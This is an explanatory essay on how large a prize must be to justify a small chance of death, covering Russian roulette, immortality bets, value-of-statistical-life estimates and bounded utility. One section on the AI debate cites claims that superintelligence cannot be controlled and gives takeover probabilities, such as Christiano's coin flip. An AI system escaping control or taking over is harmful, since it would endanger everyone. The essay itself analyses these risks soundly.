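# Russian roulette with a prize: what reward could justify a few percent risk of death

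## The bet and the forms it has taken

Russian roulette is a game in which a player loads one cartridge into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at their own head and pulls the trigger. In the usual game the survivor wins nothing. With a prize, the game becomes a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The question is how good the prize must be before a sensible person would play. People face versions of this problem when they accept some chance of death for the sake of something else, as in dangerous jobs and risky operations. Since 2023 the game has also become a common comparison in arguments about artificial intelligence.

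A complete statement of the bet gives the *death risk* (the probability that taking the bet kills the person), the prize for surviving, and what happens to someone who declines. People often leave out the last part. Someone who declines usually keeps the life they already had, including its ordinary dangers, so a bet that looks mad to a healthy student can look fair to someone with a year to live.

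### The revolver, the pill and the Faust parameter

The simplest version of the bet uses a revolver and a cash prize. With one bullet in six chambers, the risk of death is one in six, or 16.7 percent. A survivor receives, say, $1 million, while anyone who declines keeps their current wealth and life expectancy.

Another version replaces the gun with a pill that kills 5 percent of the people who take it and stops the rest from ageing. The pill is a common thought experiment without a known author. The closest published version is a bet that the economist Bryan Caplan posted on Econlib (2008) as *The Immortal Dilemma*. With probability p you live forever at your current age, and otherwise you die at once, painlessly. Caplan asked for the lowest p a person would accept. He could not easily go below one in three himself, a death risk of about 67 percent, and he was unenthusiastic even at 50 percent.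 His readers' limits varied widely. One, in their early twenties, balked at a death risk over 5 percent but expected to accept much worse odds at age 50. Another, whose children had grown up, would have taken the bet, without much enthusiasm, at a death risk of 95 percent.

In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed both the prize and the stake. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as those questions have answers. His examples included the true quantum theory of gravity and what came before the Big Bang. He wrote that his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02". The whole species takes this bet, and if it declines, it carries on without the answers.

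Some readers took the 0.02 for a forecast. Two weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that it was the risk he would tolerate, and that he had not yet said how large he thought the risk was. He then put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 percent as well, with a similar or perhaps higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. Because his forecast roughly matched his tolerance, the answers alone would leave him close to undecided, but the chance of saving humanity led him to favor proceeding, "with extreme caution". One commenter on the first post had already argued that nobody could reasonably put the risk below 0.3, which is a reason to stop if the tolerance is 0.02.

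### Expected value, expected utility and the break-even risk

The *expected value* of a bet is the sum of its outcomes, in raw units such as dollars or years, each multiplied by its probability. Someone with 40 years left who plays one round of Russian roulette for no prize has a one in six chance of losing all 40, an average loss of 6.7 years. For the same person, a 5 percent risk of death means an average loss of 2 years, and a 2 percent risk means a little under ten months.

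Measuring the bet in expected dollars gives sillier results. A revolver game with a $1 million prize has an expected value of about $833,000, and one with a $10 prize has an expected value of $8.33. Dying and declining to play both count as winning zero, so playing for any prize, even one cent, beats declining.

*Expected utility* mends this by averaging how much each outcome matters to the person. Set being dead at 0 and life as it now stands at 1 (the two fixed points are arbitrary, like freezing and boiling on a thermometer), and let U be the utility of life with the prize. With a death risk of p, taking the bet yields (1 − p) × U and declining yields 1. The bet is worth taking as long as

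p < 1 − 1/U

and the right-hand side is the *break-even risk*, the highest death risk at which the bet is still worth taking for that prize. A prize that makes life a quarter better (U = 1.25) has a break-even risk of 20 percent, just enough to cover a six-chamber revolver. In the other direction, the prize must improve life by 20 percent to justify the revolver, by a little over 5 percent to justify the pill, and by about 2 percent to justify a risk of 0.02. Aaronson's Faust parameter is a break-even risk under another name. If he is consistent, a world with the answers is worth to him at most 1.02 times a world without them.

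The hard part is estimating U, which nobody can look up. Caplan (2018) returned to his bet on a fair coin, in which heads brings healthy immortality and tails brings instant death. The expected number of years seems to be infinite, and he found it hard to imagine that the rest of a natural life is worth more than a 50 percent chance of eternity, even if extra years lose some of their value. Yet he suspected that almost no one would take the deal, and he shuddered at it himself. If so, either people value extra years far less than a simple count suggests, or they are turning down a good bet.

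*Risk aversion*, written γ (gamma), measures how fast extra money or extra years lose value as a person has more of them, with zero meaning no loss. A common formula makes utility proportional to the amount raised to the power 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.5 a fortune of $4 million is worth only twice as much to a person as one of $1 million. For years of life, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), draws on estimates from health economics and uses values from 0.15 to 0.35, with 0.26 as the middle case. Suppose a treatment would lengthen a person's remaining life from 40 years to 60. With γ = 0, the break-even risk of death is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. With γ = 0.26, it is 26 percent. Risk aversion of this size lowers the acceptable risk only modestly, so Caplan's shudder needs some further explanation.

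The *annual death rate* is the probability of dying within a year from ordinary causes. Bostrom puts it at 0.05 to 0.08 percent for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries. If a pill permanently froze someone's rate at 0.07 percent, they would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). This is what "ageless" realistically means in the pill bet, since accidents and infections would still kill people, though rarely. Caplan's "forever" is a bigger prize, and several of his readers asked which of the two he was offering.

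### Six chambers, twenty or fifty

A death risk of a few percent is well below the one in six of a six-chamber revolver with one bullet. Still with one bullet, a 5 percent risk would require 20 chambers, and a 2 percent risk would require 50.

The usual unit for small risks is the *micromort*, a one-in-a-million chance of death. Driving about 250 miles carries a risk of one micromort, according to *How Will You Die?*, an essay from the software company AE Studio. A healthy person in their early twenties has a 0.07 percent chance of dying from any cause in a year, or about 700 micromorts.

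| Bet | Death risk | Micromorts | Same risk in driving | Same risk in years of a healthy young adult's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolver | 16.7% | 166,667 | 42 million miles | 238 |
| Pill | 5% | 50,000 | 12.5 million miles | 71 |
| Faust parameter of 0.02 | 2% | 20,000 | 5 million miles | 29 |

Even the mildest of these bets carries an enormous risk by everyday standards. A 22-year-old who accepts a 2 percent risk of death takes on at once the risk that would otherwise build up over 29 years at a young person's death rate. The revolver's 16.7 percent risk is eight times as large, equal to more than two centuries at that rate, and a prize that easily justifies 2 percent may come nowhere near justifying it.

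### The revolver in the AI debate

The comparison with AI concerns *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. In August 2023 Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, published *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* in the magazine Nautilus. They argue that nobody can control such a system even in principle. People would have to explain and predict its choices and check both the explanations and the predictions, but predicting everything a mind will do takes a mind of equal power. In their view, the best anyone can hope for is "safer AI", which still amounts to playing Russian roulette with humanity "with a live round in almost every chamber".

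Taken literally, that is a death risk of 80 percent or more, far above a few percent. Hunt and Yampolskiy also write that when the stakes are this high, merely probabilistic confidence in control is unacceptable. This is stricter than their claim about the chambers, because it rules out any risk of death, whatever the prize.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the same image to object to who is playing. At a press roundtable in April 2024, he called it unacceptable that private entities play "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain", as the United Nations telecommunication agency reported in *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*. In February 2026, he told the news agency AFP that for governments to let companies do this is "a total dereliction of duty" (Fortune 2026). He gave no probability in either remark,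 and his objection would still apply if the probability were fairly low.

Other people do give probabilities, mostly far above Aaronson's. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside an AI laboratory can use a 10 percent chance of doom as shorthand for deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while hardly anyone would accept the same figure from a plane or a drug. That figure corresponds to one bullet in a ten-chamber revolver, or 100,000 micromorts. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and joined its board in September 2026, gave a higher figure in a lecture that November. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he expected "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover" if developers build as fast and as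 carelessly as they can. A takeover need not kill everyone, though Christiano has written that most people could die in one.

Others reply that the prize is large enough. Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends speeding AI up largely because he expects it to bring the billions of people now alive faster medical progress and much greater prosperity. Bostrom, who cites Hunt, Yampolskiy and Russell by name, thinks superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than Russian roulette. He compares 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence to 1,400 with it, which gives a break-even risk of 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. By that arithmetic, Christiano's coin flip is a good bet, and so is Russian roulette with five rounds in the revolver. In reply, Olle Häggström guesses in *Full speed ahead!*, without survey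 evidence, that an average person offered a 1,000-year life in exchange for even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe would think the question deranged.

### What the answer turns on

Disagreement about γ can't explain a gap as wide as 1 percent to 97 percent. Part of it comes from what people think the prize is worth. In 2021 Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey asked about 900 American adults whether they would use a treatment that let them live forever and carried no risk of death. Lifeboat Foundation's *New study finds most adults would not take a life extension pill* (2021) reports that 33 percent said yes, 42 percent said no and 25 percent were unsure. The sample consisted of psychology students and healthy older people, so the shares may not hold for the country. Anyone who would refuse the treatment even when it is safe puts U below 1, so they would not accept any risk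 of death to get it.

The break-even risk also depends on what happens if we decline the bet. Hunt and Yampolskiy write that there is no hurry to develop superintelligence, while Bostrom counts the 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes as losses from waiting. The formula set the value of declining at 1. If that value is D instead, the break-even risk becomes 1 − D/U, which shrinks as the alternative improves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, propose an alternative in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recommend that people who would gamble everyone's life for a chance at their own immortality pay instead to have their brains preserved after death until medicine can revive them. They think the odds are better that way,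 and nobody else has to die. It is unclear whether revival will ever work, but if it has any real chance, D is higher than Bostrom's 40 years.

The bets also differ in who bears the risk. Caplan hesitated over immortality mainly because the people he cares about would suffer more from his death than they would gain from his living forever. With the revolver and the pill, those people would lose a friend or a parent but stay alive. Aaronson's 0.02 is the risk he would accept of a catastrophe that would kill them too, along with everyone else, and U in the formula measures only how much the prize matters to him.

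## What people are paid for small risks of death

Nobody can look up U, the value of life with the prize, so economists start from choices people have already made. Millions of people accept a little extra risk of death at work, and if employers have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs, the extra pay is roughly what people want in return for the risk. Economists use these pay gaps to calculate the *value of a statistical life*, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death.

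### From a pay gap to a value

Suppose two jobs are alike except that one kills 1 more worker in every 10,000 each year and pays $1,000 a year more. Dividing the extra pay by the extra risk gives $1,000 / 0.0001 = $10 million. For every 10,000 people in the riskier job, employers pay an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more person dies.

The same calculation works for safety that people buy. In its explainer *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying that year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The agency warns against reading this figure as the price anyone has put on their own certain death. It has proposed a plainer unit, dollars per one-in-a-million risk of death (a micromort). In that unit, a value of $10 million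 is $10 per micromort.

Real jobs differ in many ways at once, so economists collect data on large numbers of workers and fit an equation of this form:

ln(wage) = a + b × (risk of death) + (effects of the worker's and the job's other features)

The other features include age, education, years of work, industry and occupation. If those stay the same, b is roughly the proportion by which the wage rises for each extra unit of risk. If risk is measured in yearly deaths per 10,000 workers and b is 0.02, a worker on $50,000 earns about $1,000 more for each extra death per 10,000, which again gives a value of $10 million.

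Leaving out a feature can distort b badly. *Revisiting EPA's VSL* (Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick, 2023) reviews the American studies, including one by Scotton from 2013 in which adding industry and occupation to the equation cut the estimated value of a statistical life by about 60 percent. Some industries pay well for reasons unrelated to danger, and without these controls the high pay looks like compensation for risk. Several analyses have found that leaving out injuries changes the result very little, even though injuries are far more common than deaths. In 2015 about 3 in 100 American workers had a nonfatal accident or illness that kept them off work, while about 4 in 100,000 died in accidents.

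The risk figures must also be accurate. Early researchers usually had death rates only for whole industries, so they assigned a mining company's accountants the same risk as its miners. Newer studies use the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a government count that gives death figures for more than 720 combinations of industry and occupation.

### The official figures

Governments use these values to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) uses $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices. The department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses $14.1 million for risks that people face in 2026, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values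 for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The central value in the EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) is $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, or a little under $12 million in 2025 prices.

Australia's Office of Impact Analysis recommends a far lower value in *Value of statistical life* (2026), A$5.9 million in 2025 dollars, or roughly US$4 million. All of these values amount to small sums per micromort. Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* puts the risk of running a marathon at seven micromorts, which is worth about $100 at the Department of Transportation's rate.

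The gaps between agencies come largely from their choice of studies. The EPA averages 26 estimates from papers published between 1974 and 1991, which range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. It concedes that the studies are dated and may contain large measurement errors. HHS takes the midpoint of a newer review, $9.0 million in 2013 dollars, and raises it by about 55 percent for inflation and income growth. Australia still relies on a figure of A$3.5 million from a 2007 review, which officials have since raised in line with wages. Banzhaf, in *The Value of Statistical Life*, suggests that part of the trouble is that there are now so many reviews that choosing one is as hard as choosing a single best study.

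Officials also convert the value of a life into a value per year of life. HHS assumes a 40-year-old with 40.7 years left and discounts future years at 3 percent a year, which makes them equivalent to 23.1 present years. Kearsley calculates that each of these is worth $14.1 million / 23.1, or about $611,000. The Australian figure, at the same discount rate, is A$253,000.

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting soot and ozone, saying it was not yet confident enough in the modeling. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, call this a break with decades of practice under both parties. They point out that the agency still reports what companies pay to comply, which leaves no dollar value for the benefits to compare with those costs.

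### Dangerous jobs over a career

The average American job carries a very small risk of death. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations* gives 3.3 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers for 2024, or 33 micromorts a year. The rate for logging is 110.4, about 33 times as high.

| Occupation | Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, 2024 | Deaths in 2024 | Death risk over 30 years | Extra yearly pay at $14.2 million per statistical life |
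|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging workers | 110.4 | 51 | 3.3% | $15,200 |
| Fishing and hunting workers | 88.8 | 24 | 2.6% | $12,100 |
| Roofers | 48.7 | 104 | 1.5% | $6,400 |
| Truck drivers and driver/sales workers | 25.7 | 950 | 0.8% | $3,200 |
| All workers | 3.3 | 5,070 | 0.1% | none |

The 30-year column assumes that the 2024 rate holds for a whole career. At 100 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, for example, the chance of surviving one year is 0.999 and the chance of surviving 30 is 0.999^30, or 0.970, so the risk of death is about 3 percent. A logger who works for 30 years runs more risk than the 2 percent Aaronson would accept on behalf of the species, and about two-thirds of the risk of the 5 percent pill.

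The last column shows the predicted pay gap between each job and an average job that is otherwise the same, based on the Department of Transportation's value. For a logger, the gap adds up to about $456,000 over 30 years. Actual pay also depends on skill, schooling and location.

These rates are only a rough guide to any one person's risk. The fishing figure comes from only 24 deaths, so a single bad storm could change it a good deal. According to WFTV, a Florida television station, falling trees and other contact with objects or equipment killed 40 of the 51 loggers, while 83 of the 104 roofers died in falls, slips and trips. A careful roofer can reduce the risk of falling, and may face much less risk than the average.

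### A percent or more at once

A few people accept as much risk in days or weeks as loggers do over many years. NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, and two ended in disasters that killed all 14 people aboard. That is a death risk of about 1.5 percent per flight, as much as a logger faces in 13 years. At the Department of Transportation's rate, that risk is worth around $210,000 per astronaut per flight, but NASA paid its astronauts government salaries, with no bonus close to that amount.

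Roughly 1 percent of the people who have climbed above base camp on Mount Everest in recent decades have died there. Clients of commercial expeditions pay tens of thousands of dollars to go. If an economist put them into a wage equation, it would give a negative value for their lives, because it leaves out the value they place on the climb.

Both groups are small and unusual, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary person would accept. Still, they are evidence that some people with plenty to live for will take a 1 or 2 percent risk of death for an experience. The experience of a job can also be part of its reward. Someone who loves working in the woods will log for less extra pay than someone who doesn't, and economists using a wage equation will mistake the difference for a lower value on staying alive.

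### How solid the pay gap is

Wage equations do not reliably find extra pay for danger. In 2003 Black and colleagues tested them for the EPA with ten commonly used data sets. As Cropper and colleagues recount, Black's team estimated 80 versions, 40 for men and 40 for women, and found a positive and statistically significant effect of risk in only 30. Black's team blamed errors in the risk figures and the overlap between risk and the controls for industry and occupation. Leaving those controls out inflates the estimated value of risk, but including them makes it unstable.

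Selective publication also makes the average published value of a statistical life too high. A negative estimate would mean that workers accept lower pay for more danger, so a researcher who gets one will probably suspect a mistake and leave it out, while estimates that are too high still get published. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, corrected for this selection and found that the average value from wage studies fell by 70 to 80 percent. That would reduce a published average of $10 million to $2 million or $3 million.

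The main defender of the wage studies is the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who wrote many of them. In *The Role of Publication Selection Bias in Estimates of the Value*, he argued that studies using the newer fatality census have less measurement error and keep higher values after correction. He then criticized most reviewers for taking from each paper only the estimate its authors thought best, which is itself a form of selection. In *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, the corrected value from all reported estimates is $8.1 million, or $11.4 million for studies with the newer fatality data. Using only the "best" estimates lowers these values to $3.5 million and $4.4 million.

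Viscusi has a point, since the correction is supposed to undo the effect of choosing a favorite result. But the full set also contains estimates that their own authors trusted less, and the choice of set still changes the answer by a factor of more than two.

Better research designs deal with some of the other problems. In 2012 Kniesner and colleagues followed the same men over time, so that pay for a lasting trait such as skill or ambition would not be mistaken for pay for danger. In 2019 Lee and Taylor used randomly assigned factory safety inspections, which makes it unlikely that hidden features of the dangerous plants explain the differences in pay. Cropper and colleagues find both estimates credible.

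Some researchers instead use surveys to ask people what they would pay for a given cut in risk. Surveys can include women and retired people, whom the wage studies mostly miss (men suffer more than 90 percent of deaths at work). However, respondents don't have to pay, and the Office of Impact Analysis cites evidence that people say they would pay more than they do when the money is real. Masterman and Viscusi also attribute about 90 percent of the average published value in survey studies to selective publication.

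Another check comes from 1987, when the federal government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstates from 55 to 65 miles per hour. Ashenfelter and Greenstone estimated that the higher limit saved drivers 125,000 hours of travel for each additional death. If each car held one person and an hour was worth $20.27, HHS's current rate for unpaid time, the time saved was worth about $2.5 million per death.

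The corrected estimates therefore run from $2 million or $3 million to about $11 million, before recent inflation. At $3 million, the extra pay for logging would be about $3,200 a year, instead of the $15,200 in the table. Hubbell and Krupnick consider the remaining uncertainty acceptable for public policy, and cite an OECD review of 277 studies from 49 countries. They may be right for decisions like how wide to make a highway shoulder, because an agency has to use some number, and leaving deaths out amounts to using zero. A range this wide is much less useful for estimating what a particular person would want for a particular risk.

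### Which workers take the jobs

Even an accurately measured pay gap between risky and safe jobs shows how much workers value their safety only if they know the risk. Suppose workers believe a job adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of death each year, and they want an extra $1,000 a year to take it. They are asking for $20 million per statistical life. If the true added risk is 1 in 10,000, an economist using that figure will calculate only $10 million. If workers overestimate the risk, the economist's estimate will be too high.

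It is easy to misjudge a risk by a factor of two. After the first shuttle disaster, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated it, found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle at around 1 in 100 and its managers at around 1 in 100,000. Surveys can avoid this problem by telling people the risk, and the better ones show it as colored squares in a grid, but people may still misunderstand it. Someone who wants a consistent rate per micromort should pay about twice as much for twice the reduction in risk. In the surveys that Cropper and colleagues reviewed, people always paid more for a larger reduction, but their payments rose in proportion in only two surveys.

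Pay shows how much workers value safety only if they have other jobs to choose from as well as knowledge of the risks. If the sawmill is the only employer in the valley, it can fill a dangerous job without paying extra, and the wage equation will make its workers appear to put almost no value on safety. Some of the missing pay gaps in Black's 80 equations may come from this lack of choice rather than from bad data, but the equations don't show which.

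Money matters too. Gould and Thaler (1980), in *Public Policy Toward Life Saving*, derive the value of a statistical life, V, as

V = U(X) / (p × U′(X))

where p is the chance of survival, X is the money a person has to spend, U(X) is the utility of being alive with that money, and U′(X) is the extra utility of one more dollar. Being dead counts as zero. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person, who also has a more comfortable life to lose, so V rises with wealth. A poor worker who accepts a risk for $500 may love life as much as a rich one who wants $5,000, and simply need the money more. Agencies avoid the uglier consequence by using one value for rich and poor alike. That is fairer, but the resulting figure describes no one in particular.

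Finally, dangerous jobs tend to attract the people who mind danger least or are good at avoiding it. Employers need to pay only enough to attract the last worker they hire, and anyone who would demand more works somewhere else. A nervous office worker might want many times the going rate to spend a year logging. Following the same men over time, as Kniesner and colleagues did, does not solve this, because there is no pay gap to measure for men who would never take a dangerous job.

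Selective publication makes the estimates too high, and most of these worker problems make them too low for the average person, but nobody knows whether the two biases cancel out.

### A career compared with a single moment

A 3 percent risk of death spread over a logging career differs from the same risk taken all at once by swallowing a pill, even if the money is the same. The logger decides again every year, can quit after a near miss, and spends each year's pay before facing the next year's risk. Death also comes later on average. For a 25-year-old who would otherwise live to 80, a pill with a 3 percent death risk shortens life by an average of 1.65 years (0.03 × 55). If the same risk is spread evenly over 30 years of work, those killed die at 40 on average, and the average loss is about 1.2 years (0.03 × 40).

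Control may matter as much as timing. A Russian roulette player has no control over the risk, unlike a logger, who has some control over where to stand when a tree comes down. According to the EPA, how much people care about a risk can depend on whether it is voluntary, whether they can control it, and whether it is ordinary or catastrophic, among other features. Studies generally find that voluntariness and control matter, but researchers disagree about how much and even in which direction.

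The wage data also cover only risks much smaller than a few percent. Gould and Thaler estimated that even a very risky occupation was unlikely to add more than 0.5 percentage points to a worker's yearly risk of death, and American logging now adds about 0.1. Multiplying the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life by the pill's 5 percent risk gives $710,000, but that value applies only to small risks, because each extra dollar is worth less than the last and only a survivor can spend the money.

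Gould and Thaler imagine someone who has to play Russian roulette and can pay beforehand to have a bullet taken out. In their example, a person with $10 would pay $2.35 to raise the chance of survival from 90 percent to certainty, and $7.68 to raise it from 10 to 20 percent. Each payment buys ten percentage points, but the second is larger because money is worth much less to someone who will probably not live to spend it.

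## Why no sum of money may be enough

At $10 per micromort, the payment for the pill's 5 percent risk of death would be $500,000, which is too low because only a survivor can spend the money and each extra dollar is worth less than the last. Allowing for survival raises the payment only to $500,000 / 0.95, or about $526,000. The falling value of extra dollars matters more, because it makes the required payment grow faster than the risk. Above a certain risk of death, everything money could still improve may not make up for the danger, and then no payment is enough.

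### The price of avoiding a risk and the price of taking one

Economists measure what a risk is worth to someone in two ways. *Willingness to pay* is the most a person would pay to remove the risk, and *willingness to accept* is the least they would take to run it. The price Gould and Thaler's player would pay to remove a bullet from the gun is a willingness to pay, while the prize a player would demand for pulling the trigger is a willingness to accept. The two amounts are nearly equal for tiny risks, but the gap widens as the risk grows, because wealth limits what people can pay but not what they can demand.

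In *Your Money or Your Life*, Smith and Keeney (2005) consider an imaginary 30-year-old professor, Jack, who earns $60,000 a year and comes up for tenure at 40. They calculate the most he should pay now to avoid a risk of death at 40 and the least he should take now to accept it. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, these amounts are $6,381 and $6,494. For 1 in 100, they are $59,498 and $71,001. As the risk grows, the most he would pay levels off at about $1.1 million, since paying more would leave him with a life he likes no better than death. The least he would accept keeps rising, and at a 5.7 percent risk no finite sum is enough.

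Smith and Keeney measure Jack's life in years of perfect health. His remaining life would be worth 44.15 such years with unlimited money and is worth 42.18 with the income he expects, so unlimited money would add about two years. If he died at 40, he would lose about 34 years on average. The limit is therefore 5.7 percent, because 5.7 percent of 34 years is about two. If he had to run the risk today, with all 44 years at stake, the limit would be 4.5 percent by the same arithmetic, and no fee would persuade him to swallow the 5 percent pill.

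The gap between the two prices is wider in studies of real people than this kind of model predicts. Hammitt's lecture slides, *Valuing Health Risks*, cite a 2014 review he wrote with Tunçel. On average, people wanted 5.1 times as much to give up health and safety as they would pay to get it, compared with 1.6 times for ordinary private goods. Jack's ratio for a 1-in-100 risk is only 1.2. Limited wealth can't explain a fivefold gap when the risks are small, and Hammitt lists the gap among his reasons for doubting that people know their own preferences.

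### Howard's black pill

Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford University, had found a similar limit 25 years earlier. His 1980 paper *On Making Life and Death Decisions*, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), also defines the micromort. In the paper, a person is offered x dollars to take a black pill that kills instantly and painlessly with probability p. Howard asks how large x must be for the person to be indifferent between accepting and refusing.

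His example is a 25-year-old man who has 46.2 years left on average and spends $20,000 a year beyond what he needs for bare survival. The man would need 2 percent more spending to make up for losing 1 percent of his life, and he is indifferent between his present $20,000 a year and a coin flip between $17,000 and $26,000. If he survives the pill, he uses the x dollars to buy an annuity, which pays him a fixed sum every year until he dies.

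For a risk of 1 in 10,000 he needs $243, which is $2.43 million per statistical life. Howard recommends that rate for risks up to about 1,000 micromorts, or 0.1 percent, and it remains a fair approximation up to about 1 percent. Above that, the payment rises faster and faster until it becomes infinite at a death risk of 10.3 percent, so no amount of money would get this man to play Russian roulette.

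The limit comes from the utility scale, which puts death at −1 and unlimited spending at 0. The man's present life is at −0.103, so he is already about 90 percent of the way from death to the best life money can buy. If the pill kills more than 10.3 percent of the time, even unlimited money would add too little utility to make up for the risk.

Howard assumes that enough money can make up for a short life. This favors the bet, because a man who may die young anyway has more to gain from the prize. If the same man knew he would live exactly 46.2 years, his present life would be at −0.036, and he should refuse any risk above 3.6 percent.

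The same paper also considers the opposite case, a white pill that removes a danger the man already faces, such as the risk from an operation. He would pay at most $363,000 for it, even if he were otherwise certain to die, because that is what an annuity of $20,000 a year costs at his age. Howard argues that a person can consistently refuse every offer for their life and still have a limit on what they can spend to save it. This is his answer to critics who had objected that a finite value of life implies people would sell their lives for that sum.

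The man isn't especially timid. Suppose his chance of dying were twice as high in every remaining year, a risk that some people equate with heavy smoking. His life would be 7.8 years shorter on average, and he would accept that for $212,000. One round with a revolver would shorten his life by almost as much on average (46.2 / 6 = 7.7 years), yet he would not play for any sum. The smoker loses years mostly in old age and has decades to enjoy the money first, while the roulette player may die immediately.

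### A ceiling from the value of a year of life

Howard's limit depends on one imaginary man's answers about coin flips. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, has a utility function that starts from the value of a statistical life instead. Let c be a person's yearly spending, counted so that the American average of about $40,000 is 1. The utility of a year of life is

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

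and being dead counts as 0. If γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks toward zero as spending rises, so u(c) creeps up toward ū without ever passing it. This is *bounded utility*, a scale of value with a ceiling that no amount of the good can pass. The constant ū also keeps life better than death, since without it every life would have a negative value.

To find ū, Jones divides a $10 million statistical life by the 40 years that a 40-year-old may have left. This gives $250,000 for a year of life, or about 6 times average spending. The value of a year, as a multiple of a person's spending, is u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is the utility of a little extra spending. For an average person, c and u′(c) are both 1, so u(1) must be 6. Then ū = 6 + 1/(γ − 1), which is 7 when γ = 2 and 6.5 when γ = 3.

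Jones uses the function for a planner who decides on behalf of society, so the one-person results below are a new calculation and not his. They assume someone who bets alone, has no heirs, and spends the same amount every year for life. The most that money can do is raise u from 6 to ū, so the break-even risk for unlimited wealth is

1 − 6/ū = 1 / (1 + 6(γ − 1))

or 14.3 percent at γ = 2 and 7.7 percent at γ = 3. At γ = 2, unlimited wealth makes life only a sixth better (7/6 = 1.17). A revolver with one bullet in six chambers requires a prize that makes life a fifth better, and no prize in money is that good.

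A finite prize can compensate for smaller risks. At γ = 2 the bet breaks even when (1 − p) × (7 − 1/c) = 6, which gives c = (1 − p) / (1 − 7p). The table shows the multiple of current yearly spending the winner would need for life. The second column scales up the rate for small risks, which is the mistake in the $500,000 price.

| Death risk | Small-risk rate scaled up | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
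| 1% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 5% | 1.30 | 1.37 | 1.46 | 1.65 |
| 10% | 1.60 | 1.95 | 3 | no multiple is enough |
| 14% | 1.84 | 2.66 | 43 | no multiple is enough |
| 16.7% (one bullet in six) | 2.00 | 3.32 | no multiple is enough | no multiple is enough |

At a 1 percent risk, the columns hardly differ. At 5 percent and γ = 2, an average American needs about $18,500 more a year, compared with $12,000 at the scaled-up rate. Over 40 years, ignoring interest, that is $738,000 instead of $480,000. A 10 percent risk takes $80,000 more a year, and a 14 percent risk takes about $1.7 million more a year. At 14.3 percent, no amount of money is enough.

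Concentrating a risk on fewer people also raises the total payment needed to compensate them, as Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) point out in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*. Suppose 100 people split one bullet's worth of risk, so that each faces a 1 in 600 chance of death. At γ = 2, each would accept that risk for about $405 more a year, or about $40,000 a year in total. One person would not take the whole risk for any sum, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

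The 6 in the formula is only as reliable as the wage studies behind it. If a statistical life is worth $3 million, as some of the corrected estimates suggest, a year of life is worth about 1.9 times average spending. The ceiling at γ = 2 then rises to 35 percent, and a 60 percent raise for life would justify one round with the revolver. The HHS figure of $611,000 for a year of life is about 15 times average spending and lowers the ceiling to 6 percent, well below the revolver's risk of about 17 percent. So whether any sum could justify a round depends on how much extra employers pay for dangerous work, which is uncertain.

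The ceiling also depends on present income. At γ = 2 it is 1/(7c), which is 7 percent for someone who spends $80,000 a year and 29 percent for someone who spends $20,000. By this function, the poorer person breaks even on one round of Russian roulette for a prize of another $20,000 a year, just enough to reach the average American's spending. Jones notes that people on low incomes would be more willing to risk their lives for higher living standards. They have as much to lose as anyone else but more to gain from money.

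### How fast money loses its value

With γ = 1, utility has no ceiling. It grows with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling adds the same amount however rich the person already is. Playing with one bullet in six chambers is worth it for 3.3 times average spending, or about $133,000 a year. A 50% risk of death requires 403 times the average, or $16 million a year. Even five bullets could be justified in principle, but the spending required would be thousands of times the yearly output of the world economy.

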